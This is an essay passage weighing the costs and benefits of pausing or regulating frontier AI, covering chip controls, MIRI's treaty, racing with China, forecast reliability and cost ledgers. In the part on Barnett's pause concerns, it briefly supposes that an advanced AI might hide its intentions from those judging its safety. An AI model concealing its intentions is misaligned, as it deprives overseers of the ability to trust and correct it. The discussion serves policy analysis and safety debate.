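The value placed on a life can also be used to estimate how much a country should spend on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income during the covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income. Jones found that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk would be justified in most of the cases he modelled, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

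By this standard, the rules Alexander priced are very cheap. At 2% of a $75 billion training run, they would cost $1.5 billion. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the rules would be worth the cost if they lowered the risk of extinction by one chance in 2.3 million. If Krishnan is right about friction and the true cost is ten times higher, they would need to lower the risk by one chance in 230,000.

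A rule that doesn't lower the risk at all would still waste money. Krishnan doubts that the current proposals lower it much, and this is a better objection to them than their price.

### What AI has added to output so far

Economists' estimates of what existing AI adds to the economy are much smaller than Jones's 10% a year. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over by the average saving on that work. If he is right, delaying all the gains by a year would lower output by less than 0.1% during the delay. Jones's assumptions imply a loss about a hundred times as large.

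Studies of particular jobs have found bigger effects. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant solved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. But customer support is a small part of the economy, and a gain in one job doesn't show how much faster the whole economy will grow.

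These results are a poor guide to what a pause on frontier development would cost, because the support workers were using an existing AI model and could keep using it during a pause. Measured gains are a better guide to the cost of rules like Colorado's, which discourage people from using the AI they already have.

They are even less informative about superintelligence. Acemoglu counted savings on existing tasks but left out any speedup in research across the economy, which in Jones's account could bring growth of 10% a year. Jones estimates that reaching that rate would require the number of researchers, human or artificial, to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. Small gains so far don't rule out such growth, since companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology, as they did with electricity. A faster rate of useful discoveries outside AI would be better evidence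 than another study of office work.

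## Political costs and the ways a pause could backfire

Political harms, such as a more powerful state or a lost lead over a rival, are harder to measure than lost lives or income. They have no units, and their size would depend on how governments carried out a policy they have never tried. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or just a campaign for one, could do harm apart from delaying the benefits of AI.

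### What could go wrong

A pause might move AI work instead of stopping it. Developers could continue in secret, or in countries that care less about safety. If the pause exempted national security, AI work would shift from companies to the military, where the public sees less of it and it may focus on weapons. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat, or fight over accusations of cheating.

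Bostrom also worries about enforcement. Governments might build a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, or they might write bad rules that slow useful products without addressing the real dangers.

A premature pause could make later ones harder. If nothing dramatic happened, people might decide the pause had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. A campaign for a pause could also radicalize some supporters and unite AI companies against safety researchers. A short moratorium could become a permanent ban. Other risks include a recession, longer exposure to the dangers of existing AI, and the compute overhang.

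Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this. Nor can one simply add up the failures, because some exclude each other. For example, a pause that collapses within months because countries cheat can't also last forever. He allows that a failed campaign might do some good, such as by bringing in more money for safety research.

A supporter of a pause commented under the paper on LessWrong that its list was mostly straw men. The commenter argued that cheating, bad rules and work moving abroad would happen only if a pause failed, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, so there would be no overhang. The commenter also thought a recession unlikely, since the world economy had prospered before without advanced AI.

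The answer about failed pauses is weak, because people who campaign for a pause can't ensure that governments will run it well. Suppose that a well-run pause would lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points and a botched one would raise it by five. Campaigning would then reduce the risk on average only if governments ran the pause well more than a third of the time. The answer about recession is also weak, because investors have bet heavily on AI, and a pause could cause a downturn by disappointing them even if the economy could do without the technology.

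The reader's point about timing is stronger. A pause in 2023 might have looked pointless in hindsight, but the reader doubts that one in 2026 would. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who has long funded work on AI risk, was hopeful about an early ban even if it began with weak enforcement at home and none abroad, because it would signal how seriously a government took the threat. He had "very low confidence" in this view. Pollsters could survey the same people before and after a restriction that ends without incident to measure whether early action builds support or uses it up.

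Some supporters of a pause have become more worried about these failures. In the 2026 post *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, one supporter writes that a conversation with an AI researcher left them "more wary of pausing".

The dangers also depend on who pauses. The leading company can use part of its lead to take extra care without a new regulator, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom thinks the current lead is only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, with more risk that officials favour the military or keep the ban too long. A worldwide ban without military exemptions would prevent that favouritism, but it is the most likely to become permanent because nobody anywhere would be developing AI. Tighter enforcement makes it less likely that work moves elsewhere, but more likely that the ban leads to tyranny or never ends.

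### What MIRI's agreement would forbid

The people at MIRI who propose a halt of up to several decades have drafted a treaty, which shows what strict enforcement would involve. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, limits the number of arithmetic operations in each training run and bans anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column, which assumes that the chips run at half their top speed, shows why the two limits fit together.

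| Size of the training run | Rule | Time that 16 H100s would need |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned | More than two years |

People could keep using existing AI, but no company could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Training it took about four times the permitted number of operations.

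Intelligence agencies and police would look for the chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblower tips and inspections. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower, so electricity use would expose a large data centre but not the smallest illegal cluster. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether companies were training new models or running old ones, so inspectors could visit less often.

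Limits on computing power would not be enough, because the efficiency gains that limit Carlsmith's pause would weaken them too. At the rate he cites, the computation needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would fall to the legal limit in about four and a half years, and after nine years the run would need no approval. In 2023, Barnett used an estimate of the human brain's computing power to calculate that 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI.

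Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban would start with certain kinds of machine-learning research and might expand later. Inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers. This would threaten freedom more than the chip rules, because inspectors would have to watch people and judge their ideas.

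Countries that refused to join would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those measures failed, members could disrupt non-members' efforts to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky was more explicit in 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. A strict ban therefore carries some chance of war, which nobody has estimated.

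Scher and colleagues think that the present course carries more risk of authoritarian rule than their proposed treaty does. The comparison is fair, since whoever wins a race to superintelligence could also gain enormous power, but they give no figures for either risk. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council in charge, so other countries would have to trust two rivals to restrain each other.

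### Would chip rules reach ordinary computers?

Several advocates want to control hardware because it is easier to police than research. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal and founded the campaign group Evitable, wrote *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) for Fortune after the November elections. He argues that voters want a pause on AI itself, and that stopping AI is possible but means targeting the chips.

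Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) is the fullest defence of chip rules against the charge of tyranny. He defends Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that shares its name with Greenblatt's most cooperative plan. Under the plan, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, either China or the United States could halt the chips remotely.

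Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares this to how the United States controls addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, keep records and submit to inspections. Doctors and patients find the system maddening, and it sometimes contributes to shortages. But a month's supply costs about $14, and most people never notice the rules. He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year, which would cancel a 5% increase in about seven weeks.

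He argues that ordinary computers would not be covered, because an H100 costs about $40,000 and differs greatly from laptop chips. According to Plan A, training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to double, governments might have to tax it or require chips that can't train AI. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s.

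Readers who build their own computers were still worried. One runs a powerful home machine on old server parts, which become affordable as they age, and fears rules that limit what people may do with hardware they own. Others said that "AI chips" are not a natural category, since graphics and AI are both mostly multiplying and adding numbers. They expected chipmakers to design products just under any legal limit and regulators to respond by lowering it.

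Something like this has already happened with exports. In 2022 the United States restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China, and Nvidia designed versions for the Chinese market that fell just inside the limits. A year later the government tightened the rules, and the new rules also covered Nvidia's best gaming card. Americans could still buy the card without a licence, so this is evidence that limits get tightened, but not that they soon apply to the computers in people's homes.

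Alexander's defenders replied that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time. American food inspectors object to apple butter with an average of four rodent hairs per 100 grams, but not three. One reader had looked into renting out a gaming card for AI training and found it would earn barely more than its electricity cost. If home hardware were a good substitute for specialised chips, AI companies would presumably pay more for it.

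Alexander seems right about today's laptops, but his safety margin lasts only until about the mid-2030s, and a halt like MIRI's could last much longer. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, imagined a ten-year moratorium that ended with a young programmer owning a home computer as powerful as a data centre. To prevent that, governments would have to restrict consumer hardware or stop it from improving.

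Alexander also concedes that after 2030 Plan A would ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To stop a few companies from gaining too much power, the plan would make developers publish their methods and would give other countries a share of computing power. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban without the measures that spread power.

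He argues that the relevant comparison is with the surveillance people already accept. In January 2026 the Trump administration required several kinds of checks on chip customers, and few people noticed. OpenAI staff already review some alarming conversations and consider whether to call the police. Plan A would curb this practice by stopping companies from keeping consumers' chats. One reader answered that existing surveillance is also bad and doesn't justify adding more.

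The only figure in this dispute is Alexander's guess that the chip industry would move from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. He first guessed a move from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert said from the 20th to the 95th. These figures describe the burden on companies, and nobody has estimated how much the rules would raise the chance of dictatorship. A historian could start by counting how often governments used inspection systems for nuclear material, chemical weapons and addictive drugs against people outside the regulated industry. The reader who called Bostrom's list straw men pointed out that such controls have not produced global tyranny, but none of them required inspectors to supervise research as broadly as MIRI's agreement might.

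### Would a pause ever end?

In the 2023 debate on the EA Forum, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% risk that society would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay its spread by more than ten years. This is a forecast of long restrictions, not permanent ones, and it includes restrictions that might come about without any help from safety advocates.

Barnett described three ways a pause could last indefinitely. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might keep extending a temporary measure. In 2011, for example, Germany suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months, which became a step towards closing all of it. Or they might allow AI in theory but set standards that nobody could meet, such as proof that a system is safe. Barnett doubted that developers could supply such proof within decades, because an advanced AI might hide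 its intentions. Fear of a sudden jump in capabilities could also make governments reluctant to lift a ban.

Barnett lists three past moratoriums that ended fairly quickly, including the 1974 halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, and others that led to lasting bans. He counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among the lasting bans, but it collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States soon followed. The treaty banning tests above ground came two years later.

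That history reveals a tension in Barnett's case. He argues that developing AI could make a country so rich that it would have a strong reason to break any agreement, just as countries profit from becoming tax havens. If he is right, most pauses should end on their own. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, which he would accept only if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. A pause is therefore in danger of becoming permanent mainly if enforcement succeeds.

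Bostrom suggests how a pause could continue without anyone intending it to. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but always decides to wait a little longer. Competition would normally prevent this, but a single international body with wide discretion might keep postponing the launch.

wolajacy fears a loss of money more than a lasting law. If a pause ended the investment boom, on this account, the only force left to drive AI forward would be Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips. As a sign of how fragile the boom is, wolajacy cites the market's nervousness during the recent crisis around Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

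This would be a serious setback, but the argument doesn't show that it would be permanent. If the price of computing power halves every two to three years, the long-run rate that Barnett cites, it falls a hundredfold in 13 to 20 years. Many others could then afford projects that only the largest companies can afford today. AI research lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times.

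Grace finds the fear that AI development would never restart after a pause close to absurd. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out for fear of never being warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, she says, "you're probably not going to forget about it". She also asks why the present generation should sacrifice so much to prevent later generations from making the decision.

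Her reply works well against the worry about lost investment but less well against the worry about a lasting law. Germans didn't forget nuclear power, and American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990 although engineers know how to build reactors. A ban stays in place because a group wants it and has the power to defend it. So Bostrom thinks a pause is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

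The two sides also disagree about how bad a long delay would be. A ban that ends after 80 years is a small loss on the impersonal view, but on the person-affecting view it is almost as bad as a permanent one, because nearly everyone now alive would be dead. Grace is confident that people would eventually restart AI, but someone who is 60 now might not live to benefit.

The first AI restrictions of 2026 did end. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June, and Alexander notes that the government allowed one model back after the company promised more safeguards. But this restriction applied to sales, the conditions for lifting it were clear, and the company was eager to resume selling.

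If the chance of a long restriction is 30%, the middle of Barnett's range, and one in ten long restrictions never ends, then the chance of losing superintelligence forever is 3%. A pause that created all of this risk would have to lower the chance of extinction by three percentage points to offset it, or by less if life without superintelligence would still be good. The one-in-ten figure is invented. A better estimate would require a full list of technology moratoriums, chosen without regard to how they ended, with the date each one lapsed or became law.

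### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would not. If China then built superintelligence first, the world might face the same danger of extinction, now from a less careful developer, or a dictatorship with permanent military dominance.

In MIRI's proposal, Scher and colleagues accept that a national pause would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without global enforcement, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They don't estimate how long any of these developers would then need to reach superintelligence.

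According to *Stop AI now*, how quickly China caught up would depend on how hard it was racing, how far behind it was and how much it relied on copying American companies. The post still opposes a pause by one country, arguing that a few months or years would probably be too short to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Conditional pauses are one way to limit the loss. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop research on more capable models and resume if others don't follow. During the pause, its staff would work on safety and on products that use existing models. The company could begin before anyone agreed on a definition of a pause, and the most it could lose is the time it spent waiting for others to follow. Irving admits that managers would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were really following, and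 that companies seldom act on such evidence.

A joint agreement would avoid giving up the lead, but only if each side could detect cheating. One critic of Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) objected that she had assumed, without showing, that arms control of AI was impossible. Another participant replied by asking whether a moratorium on nuclear weapons was likely, given that the leaders of the United States, China and Russia describe AI as a technology they must have. Both may be right, since governments could be able to control AI and still choose not to.

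One reader of Alexander's blog predicted that the United States and China would each sign a treaty and then build data centres in secret, but another doubted that they could hide them from each other's secret services. The remote switches in Plan A would let either government stop the other's chips without trusting it. But in a conflict over Taiwan, for example, China could use the same switches to shut down AI systems that American hospitals and banks had come to depend on.

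For now the obstacle is political, since Washington and Beijing both declined Amodei's call for pacing, as Parekh reports.

Nobody has estimated the total harm from losing the lead. The added extinction risk is the increase in the rival's chance of finishing first, multiplied by how much more dangerous its AI would be. In Carlsmith's hypothetical example, the risk is 60% if the rival builds superintelligence and 50% if one's own country does. If a pause made the rival 20 percentage points more likely to win, it would add two percentage points of risk, so it would have to reduce risk by more than that through better safety. The harm from a Chinese victory that killed nobody is harder to quantify, and it depends on whether any government could control a superintelligence.

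Better evidence is available for the first part of the calculation. Researchers can track how long Chinese companies take to match each new American model, and whether the gap widens when American companies reveal less about their methods. Before signing anything, governments could also test detection by hiding clusters of chips on their own territory and sending inspectors to look for them. If inspectors found half of the remaining hidden clusters each year, a secret project that needed three years would have a one-in-eight chance of finishing undiscovered.

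## What a fair accounting would contain

Some sceptics think nobody should attempt an accounting, because nobody can estimate its most important entry, the risk of extinction. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay on their blog AI as Normal Technology. They don't mind people making such forecasts, but they oppose governments restricting anyone's freedom because of them.

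### Where a probability could come from

Forecasters can estimate some risks by counting past cases, as insurers do when they set a driver's premium from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, but that figure would describe today's systems, not the ones people fear.

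Forecasters can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often a large one should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

Estimates of the danger from AI have to rely on judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, to debate the danger for months. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

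Track records can't show whose estimates of very small risks are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. Someone who exaggerates every tiny risk can therefore keep an excellent record.

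Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that help even if existential risk from AI is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase that risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their blog, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that it is easier to predict whether a policy raises or lowers a risk than by how much, but advocates could say the same about safety research.

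### Are the benefits any easier to estimate?

The same doubts apply to most claims about what superintelligence would do for people. No superintelligence has treated a patient, so these claims can't be based on past cases. Jones and Bostrom calculate from theories, but Jones made up the yearly risks he uses, and Bostrom chose the 1,400-year lifespan in his calculation somewhat arbitrarily. Amodei's forecast of cures within five to ten years is a judgement.

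The number of people who die each year is well measured, but the harm from delay also depends on the chance that a launch goes well. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that kind of probability unknowable. A critic who says that a year's pause would lead to 28 million deaths is therefore forecasting the risk too.

Their argument from liberty is less affected by this problem. They hold that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a reason to make supporters of a ban prove their case, even if nobody can predict the benefits of AI. The argument is weaker if the banned activity endangers other people.

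A forecaster can also report ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that experts give three numbers: how sure they are that a catastrophe will happen, how sure they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. He illustrates this with a die that has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports only a one-in-six confidence in rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as four in six if all the hidden faces have stars.

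Someone who reports a 25% risk might be 25% sure of disaster and 75% sure of safety, or 0.1% sure of disaster, 0.3% sure of safety and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. In the second case, they have good reason to pay for research before doing anything drastic. Critics could report the benefits in the same way. Even with Lohn's three numbers for disaster, safety and ignorance, an official would still have to decide what to do.

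### A decision implies a weighting

The best reply to the sceptics is that a government that refuses to write down a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose Congress considers an audit rule that would cost $1.5 billion a year and have no other drawback. If Congress rejects the rule as too expensive, it is acting as if the rule would reduce the risk of extinction by less than one in 2.3 million, which is the break-even point if each American life is valued at $10 million.

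This doesn't show that Congress is wrong, and members might have other reasons for voting no, such as distrust of the agency in charge. It also doesn't show what the true figure is, but people can often tell whether a number is above or below a threshold without knowing the number. Someone who has no idea whether the risk from AI is 1% or 30% may still be confident that audits would lower it by more than one chance in 2.3 million.

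### What governments do about costs they can't measure

American agencies have long had to compare things that are hard to measure. A 1993 executive order requires them to analyse the costs and benefits of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, as the Department of Transportation explains in *Regulatory Impact Analysis*.

To compare lives with money, agencies use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 to do a job that will kill one of them on average, they receive $10 million for one expected death. Agencies value each life saved by a rule at about that much. The method works for small risks but not for near-certain death, because the amount people can pay to avoid death is limited by what they have.

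These values are still uncertain. The economist W. Kip Viscusi estimates from data on jobs that one year of life is worth $600,000 to $800,000, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). Jones used $250,000. In Jones's simplest model, where AI raises incomes but doesn't save lives, using Viscusi's values would lower the yearly extinction risk worth accepting for 10% growth from 1.7% to between 0.5% and 0.7%. If AI also saved lives, Viscusi's values would give those lives more weight.

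When agencies can't put a price on a benefit, they can ask how large it would have to be to justify the cost. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) recommends this break-even analysis for hard cases, and the break-even figures for a year's delay use the same method. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used it to assess the increase in U.S. domestic security spending after 2001. They found that the extra spending would be worthwhile only if it stopped about 1,667 attacks a year like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day. Readers didn't need to know the true risk of terrorism to see that this was implausible.

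### Which American guidance is in force?

Circular A-4 contains the government's instructions for these analyses. The Biden administration revised it in 2023, lowering the rate at which agencies discount future benefits and asking them to look at how a rule affects different groups. On 31 January 2025, the White House ordered its budget office to restore the 2003 version. The office did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 1993 order and the 2003 circular therefore apply now.

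The government has loosened these requirements for deregulation. An October 2025 memo lists benefits that agencies needn't quantify when they remove a rule, including "increases in the scope of private freedom", according to *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025). Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) write in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the administration has told agencies to repeal rules without regard to costs and benefits. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided to stop putting a money value on health when it sets air pollution limits, according to *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026).

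Even a flawed calculation has an advantage over none, because other people can check it. The EPA projected that scrapping vehicle emissions standards would bring a net benefit. Researchers who corrected its assumptions and accounting errors found a net loss of $670 billion, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026).

If a federal agency issued an AI audit rule costing over $100 million a year, it would have to publish an analysis of the rule's costs and benefits. A treaty to halt AI development probably wouldn't need one, because the 1993 executive order that requires these analyses exempts rules about foreign affairs. So the government could have a weaker duty to count the costs of a worldwide halt than the costs of an audit rule.

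### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley applied the official method to global catastrophes in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a 2023 chapter they have since updated. They wanted to show that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations don't matter at all.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe over the century, or about 1.85% a decade. The paper defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and the world population is projected to stay below nine billion over the next decade. An average American would then have about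 a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a ten-year programme of vaccine research, disease monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, costing less than $400 billion. They think it would lower the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. On their most cautious assumptions, the benefit is

0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million Americans ≈ 181,500 expected lives

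181,500 × $7 million per life ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion discounted at 7% for ten years ≈ $646 billion

Americans who are already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved. Shulman and Thornley consider a fall of 0.5 points more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost. With the Department of Transportation's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit would be more than twenty times the cost.

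The weakest number is the estimate that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This means that if we imagined many versions of the world that fit what we know, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The estimate is a judgement, though the programme would still break even if it cut the risk by only about 0.06 points.

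Their case for AI research would hold even if they were much more sceptical about the risk. They allow at most $10 billion for AI, with most of the rest going to pandemics. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by one chance in 65,000. If the median superforecaster is right and the risk is spread evenly up to 2100, it is about 0.05 percentage points per decade, and the research would need to remove only about 3% of that to break even.

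This argument is for spending money, and it has little bearing on slowing AI down, because safety research doesn't make patients wait for cures. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might slow technologies that carry only tiny risks. They add that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of cures, and they expect voters to reject such a policy. They don't estimate how much medical harm this restraint would cause.

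### What the accounts should include

Any estimate needs a specific proposal. "A pause" could mean a six-week delay at one company or decades of worldwide enforcement, so an advocate should say who must stop doing what, for how long, and what would end the pause.

A fair accounting also needs a realistic baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the measure. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this is harder for AI than for climate change. A factory gains nothing by emitting less carbon unless someone rewards it, but an AI company has to make its models controllable to sell them. Some safety work would therefore happen anyway, and advocates shouldn't credit it to a law. Critics shouldn't assume that medicine would stop advancing during a halt.

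Costs and benefits should cover the same period, and the author should state whose interests count. The choice of discount rate can settle whose interests count without the author saying so, because a high rate gives almost no weight to later generations. At 7% a year, a life saved a century from now counts for less than an 800th of a life saved today, while at 2% it counts for about a seventh.

Ranges are better than single figures, which hide how uncertain an estimate is. If the share of deaths that superintelligence would prevent is uncertain by a factor of five and the length of the delay by a factor of four, the number of lives lost is uncertain by a factor of twenty.

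The accounts should also show who bears each cost. Companies pay for audits, but slower medical progress most harms people who are old or sick, and a catastrophe could harm everyone. A single total can hide the fact that a policy helps the young but harms the old.

Losses differ in whether they can be reversed. Congress can repeal an audit law, but nobody can bring back a patient who died during a halt or a species that has gone extinct. It is therefore valuable to learn more before taking a step that is hard to undo. Suppose a two-year halt does as much harm as adding 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk. Suppose also that safety researchers have a 40% chance of using the time to remove three points of risk, and otherwise achieve nothing. On average the halt removes 1.2 points, so its net benefit is 0.5 points.

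Suppose a trial could first show whether the research works. The government would then halt only if the research works, gaining 2.3 points with a 40% chance, or 0.92 on average. That is 0.42 points more than halting without a trial, so the trial is worth about 34 million lives, less any harm from waiting for it.

### Ledger for an outside-audit law

Suppose Congress requires six leading AI companies to let independent auditors check their safety work for two years, starting in January 2027. In this example, the accounting gives equal weight to everyone now alive. It assumes that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and that superintelligence would prevent 10% to 50% of deaths.

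| Entry | Size over two years | Who is affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors and staff | $300 million to $3 billion | Companies and their customers | Rough estimate |
| Slower work inside companies | Up to ten times as much | Companies and their customers | Guess |
| Later cures | 107,000 to 535,000 lives per week of delay | Mostly old and sick people | Measured deaths multiplied by guesses |
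| Leaked secrets | Unknown | Companies, perhaps the country | No estimate |
| False reassurance | Unknown | Everyone | No estimate |
| Lower risk of catastrophe | Unknown | Everyone | No estimate |

The lower dollar figure is based on the $25 million a year that Alexander allowed for testing at each company, and the higher one on his 1% of a $25 billion training run. The baseline matters because the same companies promised in September to hire auditors. If they would keep that promise without a law, the law would cost less and achieve less.

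The audits would justify their $3 billion cost if they lowered the risk of extinction by one in 1.1 million. Even by the median superforecaster's estimate, that is only about a hundredth of the risk over two years. The audits might be worthwhile even if AI could never cause extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor want policies of that kind. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused $10 billion in damage, so audits that lowered the chance of one such attack by 30 percentage points would recover their cost.

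Delay is the entry that could reverse the conclusion. If the audits delayed superintelligence by one week, and superintelligence would have prevented half of all deaths, the audits would have to lower the risk by one chance in 15,000 to make up for the lives lost. That is about seventy times the reduction needed to justify the highest bill for auditors. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily believe that audits would achieve the larger reduction, but if the median superforecaster is right about the risk, audits would have to remove most of the danger in those two years. Lawmakers could avoid much of the delay by having auditors start work while a model is still in training.

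False reassurance could also make the law harmful, and there is good evidence on this from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported that dirty plants met the limits. At randomly chosen plants, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less. An AI audit law that took the choice of auditor away from the companies could therefore do more good than their existing promise.

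### Ledger for a two-year worldwide halt

Suppose that every country stops training more capable AI for two years but lets people keep using existing models, and that this delays superintelligence by the full two years. The table shows how many percentage points the halt would have to cut from the risk of catastrophe to offset each cost. One point is equivalent to about 82 million lives.

| Cost | Points of risk | Who bears it | Can it be reversed? | Basis |
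|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths before the cures arrive | 0.14 to 0.68 | Mostly old and sick people | No | Measured deaths multiplied by guesses |
| Lost income | 0 to 0.4 | Everyone, especially the poor | Partly | Jones's model with assumed growth |
| Other existential dangers | About 0.2 | Everyone | No | Carlsmith's guess |
| A halt that never ends | Up to 1 for each 1% chance | Young people and later generations | In principle | Guess |
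| Surveillance and concentrated power | Unknown | Researchers and the public | Sometimes | No estimate |
| Cheating by a rival | Unknown | Everyone | Perhaps not | Invented examples only |

The first three rows add up to between 0.3 and 1.3 points. An American agency that followed the 2003 circular would focus on effects within the United States, where a larger share of people die each year. This would raise the top figure for deaths from 0.68 to about 0.8.

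How much risk the halt would remove depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and how fast that danger falls. If it falls by 10% a year, as in Bostrom's main example, a two-year halt would remove 19% of it.

| Starting risk | Points removed in two years | Enough to cover the first three costs? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, the median superforecaster | 0.07 | No |
| 3%, the median AI expert | 0.57 | Only if they are fairly low |
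| 10%, as assumed here | 1.9 | Yes |

The first two starting risks are probably too low, because the ledger should use the risk of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence. The forecasters were estimating the chance of extinction by 2100, so their estimates also cover futures where nobody builds it.

The speed of safety progress is the entry most likely to change the verdict. With a starting risk of 10%, the halt removes 1.9 percentage points if the danger falls by 10% a year, but only 0.4 if it falls by 2% a year and 0.2 if it falls by 1%. The last figure is too small to offset even the lowest total. Estimates of this speed vary widely. Barnett expects a one-year pause to make no noticeable difference, while in Gan's scenario it removes 60 points.

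The halt could fail even if the research went well. At a starting risk of 10%, its advantage is between 0.6 and 1.6 points before political costs. A one or two percent chance that the halt never ended could cancel that advantage. Counting future generations would increase the loss from a permanent halt as well as the loss from extinction, so an advocate who takes the impersonal view still has to show that the halt would end.

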